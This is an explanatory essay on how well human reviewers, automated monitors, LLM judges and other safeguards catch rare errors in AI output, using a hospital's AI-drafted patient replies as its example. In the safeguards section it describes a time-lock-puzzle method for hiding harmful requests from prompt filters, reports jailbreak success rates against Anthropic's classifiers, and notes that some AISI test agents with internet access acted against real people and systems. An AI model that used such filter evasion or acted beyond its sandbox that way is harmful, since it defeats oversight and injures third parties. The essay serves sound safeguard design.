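Proper review takes time, even in a well-designed institution. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, the paper on AI in policing, explains why it might use up the time that a model saves. To find an error in an analysis, a reviewer must either already know the right analysis, in which case they didn't need the model, or work it out independently, which is the job the model was supposed to do.

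Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, contrary to the assumption above. Finding a court case that supports an argument can take a lawyer hours, but looking up whether a cited case exists takes a minute or two. Hicks describes free tools that check citations against real court records.

How much time a check leaves over depends on which errors it is meant to find. Suppose a lawyer would need ten hours to research and write a brief with ten citations, and an AI system drafts it almost instantly. In this invented example, each row includes the checks above it:

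| What the lawyer checks | Errors this can reveal | Total checking time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each cited case exists | Invented cases | 20 minutes | 9 hours 40 minutes |
| Whether each case supports the argument | Real cases that the draft misdescribes | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Whether the draft leaves out an important case | Missing cases | 9 hours | 1 hour |

The policing paper's argument is nearly right about the last row but wrong about the first. It therefore can't explain why lawyers failed to catch invented citations in court, since checking citations takes little effort, and less than any other check on the list.

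Police work often resembles the last row. Suppose an officer asks a model to summarise a 200-page case file. The officer can quickly check a date in the summary if it comes with a page number. But the summary might omit the one witness who contradicts all the others, and the officer can only rule that out by reading the whole file. At two minutes a page, that takes almost seven hours, so the model saves only the time it would have taken to write the summary.

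An agency that reads the whole file only when the stakes are high may miss some of those cases because, as the policing paper points out, nobody may know the stakes in advance. A summary of a routine incident can look like office work until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is in danger.

Checking tends to take much less effort than doing the work when the output makes definite claims and the reviewer can compare each one with a reliable record that the AI didn't write. It also takes little effort when the reviewer already knows the relevant facts from another source, as the Allegheny caseworkers did. Checking takes a lot of effort when the likely error is an omission, or when the output is a judgement that depends on weighing a lot of evidence.

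A quick check can also give reviewers false confidence. The policing paper cites research by Rein (2025) on programming tasks with automatic tests, in which code that passed the tests was often still unfit for use. The tests caught some errors quickly, but a reviewer who treated a pass as proof of quality would have missed the rest.

According to the paper, narrow tools are easier to oversee, and the Allegheny tool fits that view well. But PxDx was even narrower, since it only matched codes against a list, and a doctor could feasibly have checked a mismatch against the patient's file. Institutions therefore may not pay people to oversee a tool even when people are able to do it.

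## What makes human review catch more?

An employer willing to pay for proper review still has to choose a method. Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch rare errors, but most of them take more of reviewers' time, cause more false alarms, or both.

### Planted cases

People miss a larger share of harmful drafts when those drafts are rare, partly because they stop expecting them. The hospital can counter this by planting known harmful drafts among the real ones and immediately telling clinicians whether they caught them.

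Airports already do something similar. Many countries require a system that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags, then tells the screener that the threat was fake. The detailed results are secret, but according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airports that adopted this system detected more threats than those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging.

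The same paper describes an experiment in which 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one of two sessions, the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a target, 40 with one letter and ten with the other. In that session, students found the more frequently added letter 78.9% of the time when it appeared in ordinary displays, up from 70.5% in the session without added displays. They did not get significantly better at finding the other letter, and false alarms stayed below 2%. In another version, all the added displays contained the same letter, and students got no better at finding the other one.

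Eye tracking suggests that this happens because planting teaches people where to look. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that was often planted. If a hospital planted only wrong doses, its clinicians would probably check doses well but overlook missing warnings as often as before.

The letter experiments don't show whether planting improves people's sensitivity or only makes them more willing to object, because there were too few false alarms to calculate either measure.

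Results are less encouraging on harder tasks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search 1,000 luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half with targets, and gave feedback during the bursts. Volunteers no longer missed more targets when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same. Two later studies, of cervical cancer screeners and airport staff, found that bursts improved this ability as well. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

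Chen and Howe then compared planting targets with double reading. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The researchers instead gave each image to one reader and used the time saved to show readers extra images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. When the targets were blurry discs that imitated tumours, readers probably caught more of them than under double reading, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. The two methods were roughly equal at distinguishing images with a target from those without, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

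Most of their participants were students, so radiologists might respond differently. But a harmful reply to a patient is more like a blurry disc than a clear letter T, because a lot of sound advice resembles it. The hospital should therefore expect planting to cause false alarms.

Planting about 900 harmful drafts a year would raise the share of harmful drafts from one in 1,000 to one in 100. At two minutes each, reading them would take 30 hours. Suppose that planting made clinicians more willing to object, by the amount that suits the new rate, but no better at telling harmful drafts from harmless ones. In the earlier worked example, they would then catch 84 of the 100 real harmful drafts instead of 44, but hold up about 14,400 more harmless ones. At two minutes each, those would take another 480 hours, more than half the time the drafting tool might save. The messaging program must also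 block every planted draft from being sent, because one that a clinician missed could injure a patient.

### More than one reviewer

If one clinician missed half of the harmful drafts and a second missed half of those, a quarter would get past both. A second review helps this much only if the two clinicians tend to miss different drafts.

The evidence that two reviewers catch more than one is mixed. Chen and Howe cite Wolfe and colleagues' finding that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. But Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, cite a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers. Germany's breast-screening programme uses double reading, but detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer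 screening*.

A group's majority vote can miss more rare cases than one person does. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and other cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. The vote did better than the individuals when 25% or more of the cells were blasts.

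The reason is arithmetic. If three reviewers each have a probability *p* of being right, and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.8, voting raises the probability to about 0.90, but if p is 0.4, voting lowers it to 0.35. A majority vote strengthens whatever most people already tend to do, and adding voters strengthens it further.

An average can hide this problem. Suppose half of the hospital's harmful drafts contain obvious errors and half contain subtle ones. If each clinician catches 90% of the drafts with obvious errors and 10% of those with subtle ones, each catches 50% of harmful drafts overall. Suppose also that each clinician stops 2% of harmless drafts.

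| Who decides | Obvious errors stopped | Subtle errors stopped | All harmful drafts stopped | Harmless drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 90% | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Two, either can stop a draft | 99% | 19% | 59% | 4% |
| Seven, by majority vote | 99.7% | 0.3% | 50% | Almost none |
| Seven, any can stop a draft | 100% | 52% | 76% | 13% |

The second clinician catches only 18% of the drafts the first missed, because most of those drafts contain subtle errors. The majority vote nearly eliminates false alarms but lets almost every subtle error through. If the hospital pays for a second reviewer to prevent harm, either reviewer should be able to stop a draft.

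Epping and colleagues also tested remedies in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the cells they had to label. A third of all the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those.

When 20% of the feedback images were also blasts, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts they had to label. Groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28%. Raising the share of blasts among the feedback images to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, much as planted cases do.

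Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped the groups, because an average of probabilities keeps the doubts that a vote throws away. The researchers then used the images with known answers to correct probabilities that were systematically too low:

log-odds of corrected answer = α × log-odds of original answer + β

Here the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln[p/(1 − p)], and α and β are the values that best fit the known answers. When blasts were rare in the feedback, correcting each person's answers separately raised individuals' misses to about 58%. The group averages of these corrected answers were still far too low. For example, when a group put the chance of a blast at between 29% and 43%, about 75% of the cells were blasts. Also correcting the averages reduced the groups' misses to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

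That is a large improvement, but blasts were 200 times as common as harmful drafts are at the hospital, and having nine clinicians review each draft would cost far more than the tool saves. A cheaper version might still work. Each clinician could rate the chance that a draft is harmful, and the hospital could use planted drafts to learn what those ratings mean. If drafts rated at 5% turned out to be harmful a third of the time, the hospital would know to stop drafts with that rating. This correction would not help with errors that no reviewer suspects.

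The hospital could also give its reviewers different jobs. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite research by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type than when one person looked for all of them. A pharmacist could check doses while a nurse looked for missing warnings. Because their knowledge differs, they would probably also miss different errors.

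Clear roles also matter when a system has two overseers, because each may leave the responsibility to the other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* found this risk when it applied its framework to a hiring system with two official overseers.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy for anchoring on the AI's answer is to have clinicians form their own view before the draft appears.

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers catch more errors when they think about a case first. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which making people think about a case before deciding left them somewhat less swayed by the AI's answer, though they liked the system less. In the heart-sound experiment, however, physicians who answered first did little better than guessing once the AI was always wrong.

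These results may be compatible, because forming a view first probably helps only reviewers with separate facts to rely on, such as the allegations that Allegheny County's caseworkers had heard.

At the hospital, making a full judgment before seeing the draft would mean composing a reply, which is the work the tool is supposed to save. Clinicians could instead read the patient's message first and note in a few words what the reply must cover. The note would make omissions easier to catch by giving them something to compare the draft with. A clinician who has written "black stools, possible bleeding, see today" is unlikely to approve a draft that deals only with the repeat prescription. At 20 seconds per message, this step would take about 560 hours a year, two-thirds of the time the tool might save. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on AI-drafted messages.

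### Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases

Reviewers could spend longer on each draft if they saw fewer drafts. Selective referral uses a program to choose which cases need human review, or closer human review.

The MASAI breast-screening trial is the best example of human review catching more when targets are rare. An AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

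The final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Of the cancers found at screening or before the next round, AI-supported screening detected 80.5% and standard double reading detected 73.8%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, and AI-supported screening took 44% less reading.

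Referral alone may not explain the result, because the marks on the images may have helped as much as the scores. Sánchez adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers it led doctors to treat. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what happens when nobody looks at the cases a program classifies as safe.

According to cancer.fr, a more recent trial ran two methods in parallel on 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, radiologists read only the mammograms that the AI did not classify as low risk. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the second method excluded about two-thirds of the mammograms from human reading and increased cancer detection by 15%. It also increased the number of women called back for further tests by nearly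 15%.

Selective referral is dangerous because a person never sees the program's confident errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found by screening, but to only 45% of those that surfaced between screening rounds. More than half of the cancers that screening had missed would therefore not have qualified for a second reader. Some of these may have been invisible or absent at the time, so not all count as errors.

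If a program decides which drafts a person sees, the catch rate is

overall catch rate = share of harmful drafts referred × reviewers' catch rate on those drafts

Suppose the hospital's program refers 10% of drafts to clinicians, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Clinicians could spend five minutes on each of the 10,000 referred drafts in the same 830 hours they would need to spend half a minute on every draft. One in 125 of the drafts they read would be harmful, up from one in 1,000. If they caught 80% of the harmful ones, 36 harmful replies would get through, compared with 56 in the worked example where clinicians read everything. But even if they caught every harmful draft they read, the 20 that the program didn't refer would still get through, which is twice the hospital's limit.

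A small audit would probably miss the problem. If 20 harmful drafts are among the 90,000 that the program clears, a random check of 1,000 has about an 80% chance of finding none.

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated ways to combine referral with a broader search. SNAP helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost, so states have a strong incentive to correct mistakes before paying benefits.

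In the simulation, a statistical model gives each household a risk score, and staff search the riskiest files. Checking one part of a file takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. Alternatively, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Checking a flag takes five minutes and has an 80% chance of correcting a real error. In the combined method, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest households, and then search files without flags.

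Twenty-seven jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) start at or above 6%. Flags alone bring 19 of them below 6%, risk scores alone bring 25, and the two combined bring 26. Where risk scores alone are enough, they typically take about seven times as much of reviewers' time as the combination.

These savings depend on assumptions about an AI tool, which Chohlas-Wood did not test. The tool was assumed to flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, and 80% of its flags were assumed to be right. The savings also arise partly because the simulation makes checks of flags shorter and more likely to succeed. Caseworkers and applicants make the payment errors, which are far more common than harmful drafts at the hospital.

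The simulation is more useful for showing what flags can't do. The language model can't flag a second job that an applicant never mentions, because nothing in the file reveals it. In California, flags alone bring errors below the 6% target with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores need, but in Massachusetts, staff run out of flags before reaching the target. Flags alone are enough in 14 of the 27 jurisdictions if the simulation assumes a narrower set of detectable errors, and in all 27 if it assumes a broader one.

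Like the undisclosed job, yesterday's phone call about a patient's kidneys is not in the record, so a program that reads only the record and the draft will not refer that case for human review. The hospital could reduce the risk by sending messages to the clinician who knows the patient and letting that clinician open any draft the program has cleared.

### Time, authority and information

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer can reduce risk only if four conditions hold:

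- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires being alert enough to do so.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

The conditions help explain why formal authority is not enough. Cigna's doctors could refuse to sign a denial, but according to the former employees, they didn't open the files and so lacked epistemic access. A clinician at the end of a long shift may have the power, the record and good intentions, but be too tired to use them. The framework can help find weak points, but it doesn't measure how many more errors a reviewer would catch if an employer fixed one.

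Reviewers' authority to override a system can also be weaker in practice than on paper. Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers may let errors pass if each override requires a written explanation. The hospital could also ask clinicians to justify a random sample of their approvals, so that refusing a draft is not the only choice that creates paperwork.

Conflicting goals cause similar trouble. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns against productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must prevent unfair hiring and also pick only the best candidates. If the AI underrates some applicants, correcting it may look like failing to pick the best. At the hospital, the person who sets the daily number of messages should not be the only one who decides how long a review takes.

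Rewards can also help reviewers catch more. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had people search for several targets and found that they missed fewer of the rarest ones when those earned the highest rewards. Rarity still had a stronger effect than reward, and the researchers cite contradictory results from other experiments. If the hospital rewarded clinicians for catching planted drafts, it would also have to count their false alarms, because clinicians could catch every planted draft by stopping every draft they review.

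An employer can also use tests to choose its reviewers. Peltier and Becker found that short tests of memory, attention and personality, together with a search task in which targets were common, explained more than half of the variation in how well students found rare targets. Students who did well on these tests found more rare targets without raising more false alarms. The common-target task was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.67. An employer can run such a task in minutes instead of waiting years to see who catches rare errors. But the students were looking for letters, and the same tests may not identify clinicians who will notice a dangerous omission.

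Rotating reviewers and shortening their sessions may keep their attention from fading. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but it is unclear whether they had tired or the careless ones had reached that point sooner. An employer could test whether rotation helps by planting cases at random points in a shift and comparing the results.

Reviewers who get fewer requests have more time for each one but may not use it. In Yan's experiment, people with fewer actions to review blocked no more of the harmful ones. The contrast between Claude Code's plans and permission prompts suggests that fewer requests may help more when each covers a meaningful decision.

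### How to measure a catch rate

An employer can test any of these remedies by planting harmful drafts and counting how many its reviewers stop. If they stop all 60 planted drafts, their catch rate is probably at least about 95%, by the rule of three.

A few misses change the conclusion considerably:

| Planted drafts missed, out of 60 | Catch rate is probably at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 92% |
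| 3 | 88% |
| 6 | 81% |

The hospital needs a catch rate of at least 90% to stay within its limit, so its clinicians could miss one planted draft and still pass, but not three.

The result applies only to harms like the ones planted. If all 60 drafts contain a dose ten times too high, a perfect score doesn't show that reviewers would catch missing warnings. The hospital needs a varied set, drawn from complaints, past incidents and errors that colleagues found when they rechecked approved drafts. Some of the errors should be ones that clinicians can detect only by opening the record. Even a varied set will omit types of harm that nobody has thought of.

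The planted drafts should arrive unannounced during ordinary work. Sixty in one afternoon would measure how well clinicians do when they expect errors. Spread over a year, the same sixty would raise the share of harmful drafts only from 0.10% to 0.16%. Clinicians should know that the programme exists, as the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study did, but not which drafts are planted. If the hospital also plants hundreds of drafts to keep clinicians alert, the measured rate will hold only while the planting continues.

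A department-wide average can also hide a weak reviewer. If nine clinicians share the work, each will see six or seven of the 60 planted drafts. A reviewer who catches six out of six has only shown a catch rate of at least about 61%, which is far too low to certify anyone.

Two clinicians could instead review the same real drafts separately, so that no errors need to be invented. If the first finds 50 harmful drafts and the second also finds 41 of them, the second seems to have a catch rate of 82%. But this assumes that the drafts the first clinician missed are no harder to catch than the ones the first clinician found. In the earlier example, with its mix of obvious and subtle errors, two clinicians would have the same 82% overlap even though each caught only 50% of the harmful drafts. The method overestimates the catch rate because both clinicians miss most of the subtle errors, so those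 errors are never counted.

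## Are human monitors the only known remedy?

If a hospital's clinicians miss too many planted drafts, it could keep training them or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on their attention. Several such safeguards are known, contrary to the last step of the claim. Developers can filter training data, which works well for keeping specific knowledge out of a model. Most of the other options apply after the model has written something. Some of these safeguards stop errors that reviewers tend to miss, but all of them have gaps.

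### Automated monitors

An automated monitor is a program that checks each output and can block it. Many are classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful. The monitor blocks any output that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, as it does with a clinician's criterion. But the monitor's threshold stays where the hospital sets it, even when harm becomes rarer or the working day is long.

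Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It trains the classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules on what Claude may help with. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a more practical, updated version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

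The next generation works in two stages. A low-compute check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only passes cases on. In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. It adds about 1% to computing costs.

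Testers made 198,000 attempts to break this system and found one serious weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counts only attempts by testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, which leaves out people who were barely trying. The result indicates how hard weaknesses are to find, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful outputs that get through.

A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.05% would hold up about 50 of the hospital's harmless drafts a year, while clinicians with a rate of 2% would hold up about 2,000.

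A developer may also accept many false alarms on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. The company later wrote more detailed rules and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85%. Raising the threshold would have let more dangerous requests through, whereas retraining can help a classifier distinguish them from harmless ones. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no catch rate.

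### AI judges of medical text

A request for help with a weapon usually contains some sign of danger, but a monitor often can't tell that a draft reply to a patient is harmful without checking it against the patient's record. The usual tool for this is an AI judge, a language model that reads both and reports any problems.

In August 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested LLM judges on notes of medical consultations. The researchers took accurate notes and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the original, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones. When a judge saw only one version of the note, as it would at work, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably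 more often than perfect notes.

Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not solve the problem, probably because a missing fact leaves nothing in the note to check. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and flagged 6.2% of the perfect ones. Another caught 24.6% and flagged 2.7%. Both versions have a d′ of about 1.2, so they differ mainly in how readily they flag a note.

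These catch rates are close to those of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment, who caught a quarter to a third of planted errors. The two studies used different texts and errors, so they don't show which is better. At the hospital, the version that caught more would also delay about 6,200 harmless drafts a year.

Other results depend heavily on the task. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge agreed with physicians on 93.1% of an AI system's answers to patients' questions about surgery. That is far above chance, but when harmful answers are rare, high agreement is weak evidence that a judge catches them. If one answer in 100 is harmful, a judge that approves every answer agrees with a perfect physician 99% of the time.

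*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found that openly available judges missed 10% of the major or critical errors that clinicians had flagged in German medical text, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%. The configuration that caught the most failures also had a high false alarm rate. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which evaluated emergency triage tools, two AI judges' scores had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with clinicians' ratings.

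AI judges are particularly weak at detecting bias. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five AI judges and six clinicians rate answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The best judge matched the clinicians on four of 11 criteria, and a weighted panel of judges matched them on five. None of the judges found any demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, although the clinicians saw a potential for it in some. Nobody established independently which answers were biased, so the clinicians may have overestimated the bias or the judges may have missed it. Either way, a hospital couldn't use the judges' bias scores to find the worst answers, because virtually every answer got a perfect score.

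The Rwandan judges were better at detecting missing information than irrelevant information, which seems to contradict the August study. The difference may be because general medical knowledge is enough to see that advice about a fever should mention warning signs, whereas only the transcript shows that a particular patient mentioned an allergy. In addition, Williams and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with clinicians, not their detection of facts that researchers had removed.

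AI judges are at least cheap. The most expensive one in Rwanda cost about 12 cents per answer, while a clinician's evaluation cost $9.17.

### Harm that no practical filter can find

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that filters cannot stop every harmful output. Their main argument concerns filters that read prompts:

1. A time-lock puzzle hides a message. Anyone can create one quickly, but opening it takes a long computation that nobody can shorten.
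2. There are many ways to phrase an innocent request. An attacker can let the puzzle determine the choice of words, so that the prompt looks ordinary.
3. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and follow the harmful request inside.
4. A filter has to be much cheaper to run than the model, since otherwise one could use the filter in the model's place. It therefore can't open the puzzle in time, or even tell that there is one.

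They prove a similar result for filters that read outputs. For any model, someone could build a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter could tell the two models' outputs apart. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

Both results rest on assumptions from cryptography and on models built for the proof. Ball and colleagues admit that these models' behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses that seemed contrived have proved real before. In 2016, attackers used one such weakness to steal over $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform.

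Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This is true if "safe" means that no harm ever gets through, but we can't infer from their result how many ordinary errors a filter misses. The argument doesn't favour human reviewers either, since a clinician with half a minute can't solve the cryptographic puzzle it relies on. It gives some reason to monitor a model's internal activity as well as its text, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

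Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested frontier models and found that monitoring is also becoming harder (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### Limits on what an output can do

Some safeguards don't try to recognise harm at all. They restrict what an output can do, usually with ordinary software.

Suppose a draft tells an adult to take two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol every three hours. The hospital's messaging program requires every dose to appear in a form with separate fields for the drug, the amount and the interval. Before sending, it calculates the daily total:

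1,000 mg × (24 ÷ 3) = 8,000 mg

The hospital's list gives a maximum of 4,000 mg a day, so the program blocks the message. It will do this late on a Friday, after 10,000 harmless drafts, and even if the clinician has already clicked "approve". It catches 100% of these errors, however rare or common they are, provided the list is correct and the program works.

The limit doesn't catch other kinds of error. A draft might say "take two whenever it hurts" in the free text, or the patient might also be taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. The ibuprofen reply would pass the check too. A rule against ibuprofen for anyone with recorded kidney disease wouldn't stop it, because yesterday's phone call isn't in the record. Some patients also need more than the usual maximum of a drug, so a person must be able to approve exceptions.

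Other limits matter more for agents:

- With narrow permissions, an agent can read a medication list but not change it.
- A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can work without affecting real systems.
- If actions are reversible, a "deleted" record goes to an archive for 30 days.
- A delay holds a message for an hour, so that someone can recall it.
- A hard cap might let an agent cancel at most five appointments a day, so that one mistake can't empty a clinic.

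These limits can make an error less serious without making it less likely. A delay or an archive helps only if somebody notices the error in time.

Limits can leave gaps as well, because useful work often requires some access to the outside world. AISI gave agents internet access to test their hacking ability, and a small number of them used it to act against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber tests, tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests.

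### Models that decline when unsure

A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, when it is unsure. The hospital loses little when this happens, because a clinician writes the reply as before. But abstaining doesn't prevent errors in answers the model is confident about.

Conformal methods are statistical techniques that turn a rough measure of doubt into a guarantee. Suppose the hospital has 99 drafts that it knows are harmful, and a program that gives every draft a score for doubt. It could then choose when to abstain as follows:

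1. Score the 99 harmful drafts and sort them from the lowest score to the highest.
2. Set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score.
3. Withhold every new draft that scores at or above the threshold.

If the next harmful draft comes from the same mix as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It gets through only if it ranks among the ten lowest, so the chance of missing it is at most 10%. In general, with *n* known harmful drafts and a threshold at the *k*th-lowest score, this chance is at most k/(n + 1).

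The guarantee limits misses but not false alarms, so it holds even if the scores are useless. A program that scored drafts at random would meet it by withholding about 90% of all drafts. One with a d′ of 1.2, like the AI judges that looked for omissions, would have to withhold more than half of the harmless drafts.

The main assumption is that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. As with the clean tests, this assumption can fail when the model or patients' questions change. The hospital also needs a year of drafts to collect 99 real harmful ones, and reviewers would have to find nearly all of them, including the hardest to spot. Planting harmful drafts is easier, but then the guarantee applies only to errors like the planted ones.

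The 10% is also an average over all kinds of harm. If four in five harmful drafts contain obvious errors, the method could catch all of those and still miss half of the rest.

### Audits, incident reports and compensation

Some safeguards work across many cases instead of checking each output. An audit, for example, can reveal a bias that neither a reviewer nor an AI judge would find in a single draft. Auditors don't always have to wait for enough patients to write in, because *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes tests that change a patient's demographic details and keep everything else the same.

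For example, the hospital could run 1,000 old messages through its tool twice, adding a line to the record the second time to say that the patient has limited English. Suppose the tool offers 300 appointments without the line and 240 with it, because 80 patients lose an offer and 20 gain one. If the line made no difference, changes in each direction would be about equally common. The test is

z = (80 − 20) / √(80 + 20) = 6

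In the earlier shortlisting example, the same gap between two groups of 1,000 different people gave a z of only about 3. Comparing each message with itself removes the differences between patients, which makes the bias easier to detect.

This test finds only bias that the added line triggers. Spelling mistakes in a patient's message might have the same effect, and *Beyond Accuracy* notes that medical AI can disadvantage groups even without explicit data on them. It also recommends checking the model's explanations, because the model might give the same answer but add an assumption, such as that the patient won't take their medicine reliably.

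Incident reports can help prevent a harmful error from being repeated. If a patient reports that a reply recommended ibuprofen despite the kidney disease in their record, the hospital can search for similar replies, warn the people who received them and add a rule to block the error. This comes too late for the first patient, and it works only if someone reports the harm.

Appeals and compensation also come after the harm, but they can change how carefully the hospital checks. Suppose a two-minute check costs $4 of a clinician's time and always finds the error, and a harmful reply does $10,000 of damage. If 1 in 1,000 drafts is harmful, an unchecked draft does $10 of damage on average, so a hospital that pays for all the damage saves money by checking. But if only 5% of injured patients claim, the share Cigna expected to appeal, the hospital pays an average of 50 cents per unchecked draft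 and saves money by not checking. Making it easier to claim can therefore give the hospital a financial reason to check, which also protects patients who would never claim.

### Doing without AI, or having it check people

The hospital can also decide not to use AI for some messages. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 concern high-risk drugs such as blood thinners, and these account for half of the 100 harmful drafts. If clinicians write those replies themselves, the number of harmful AI drafts falls to 50, and the hospital gives up only about 42 of the 830 hours the tool could save. This removes the risk of a harmful AI output from those 5,000 messages, but it makes patients safer only if clinicians working alone make fewer harmful errors on them than the tool and its reviewers do together.

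Another option is to reverse the roles and have the AI check the clinician's work. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who was taken to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, who was treating him, thought he had a cold. An AI tool that reads clinicians' notes prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an unusual sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

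*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of such a tool at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor, to use their records system with or without the tool. The main measure, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not.

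After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so chance could explain the result. The trial was also too small to measure rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

The tool did improve the clinicians' recorded work. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used it. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study in the same network of clinics, clinicians with a nearly identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Better decisions may have had little visible effect on patients partly because treatment seldom failed in either group.

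Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel judged that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

In principle, reversing the roles makes an AI's misses less dangerous. If the tool overlooks a heart defect, the child is no worse off than without it, unless the clinician has started to rely on the alerts. The British breast-screening readers seem to have relied on the AI in this way when they overlooked cancers it hadn't flagged. The main drawback for the hospital is that the tool would no longer save clinicians time on replies, because they would have to write every one themselves.

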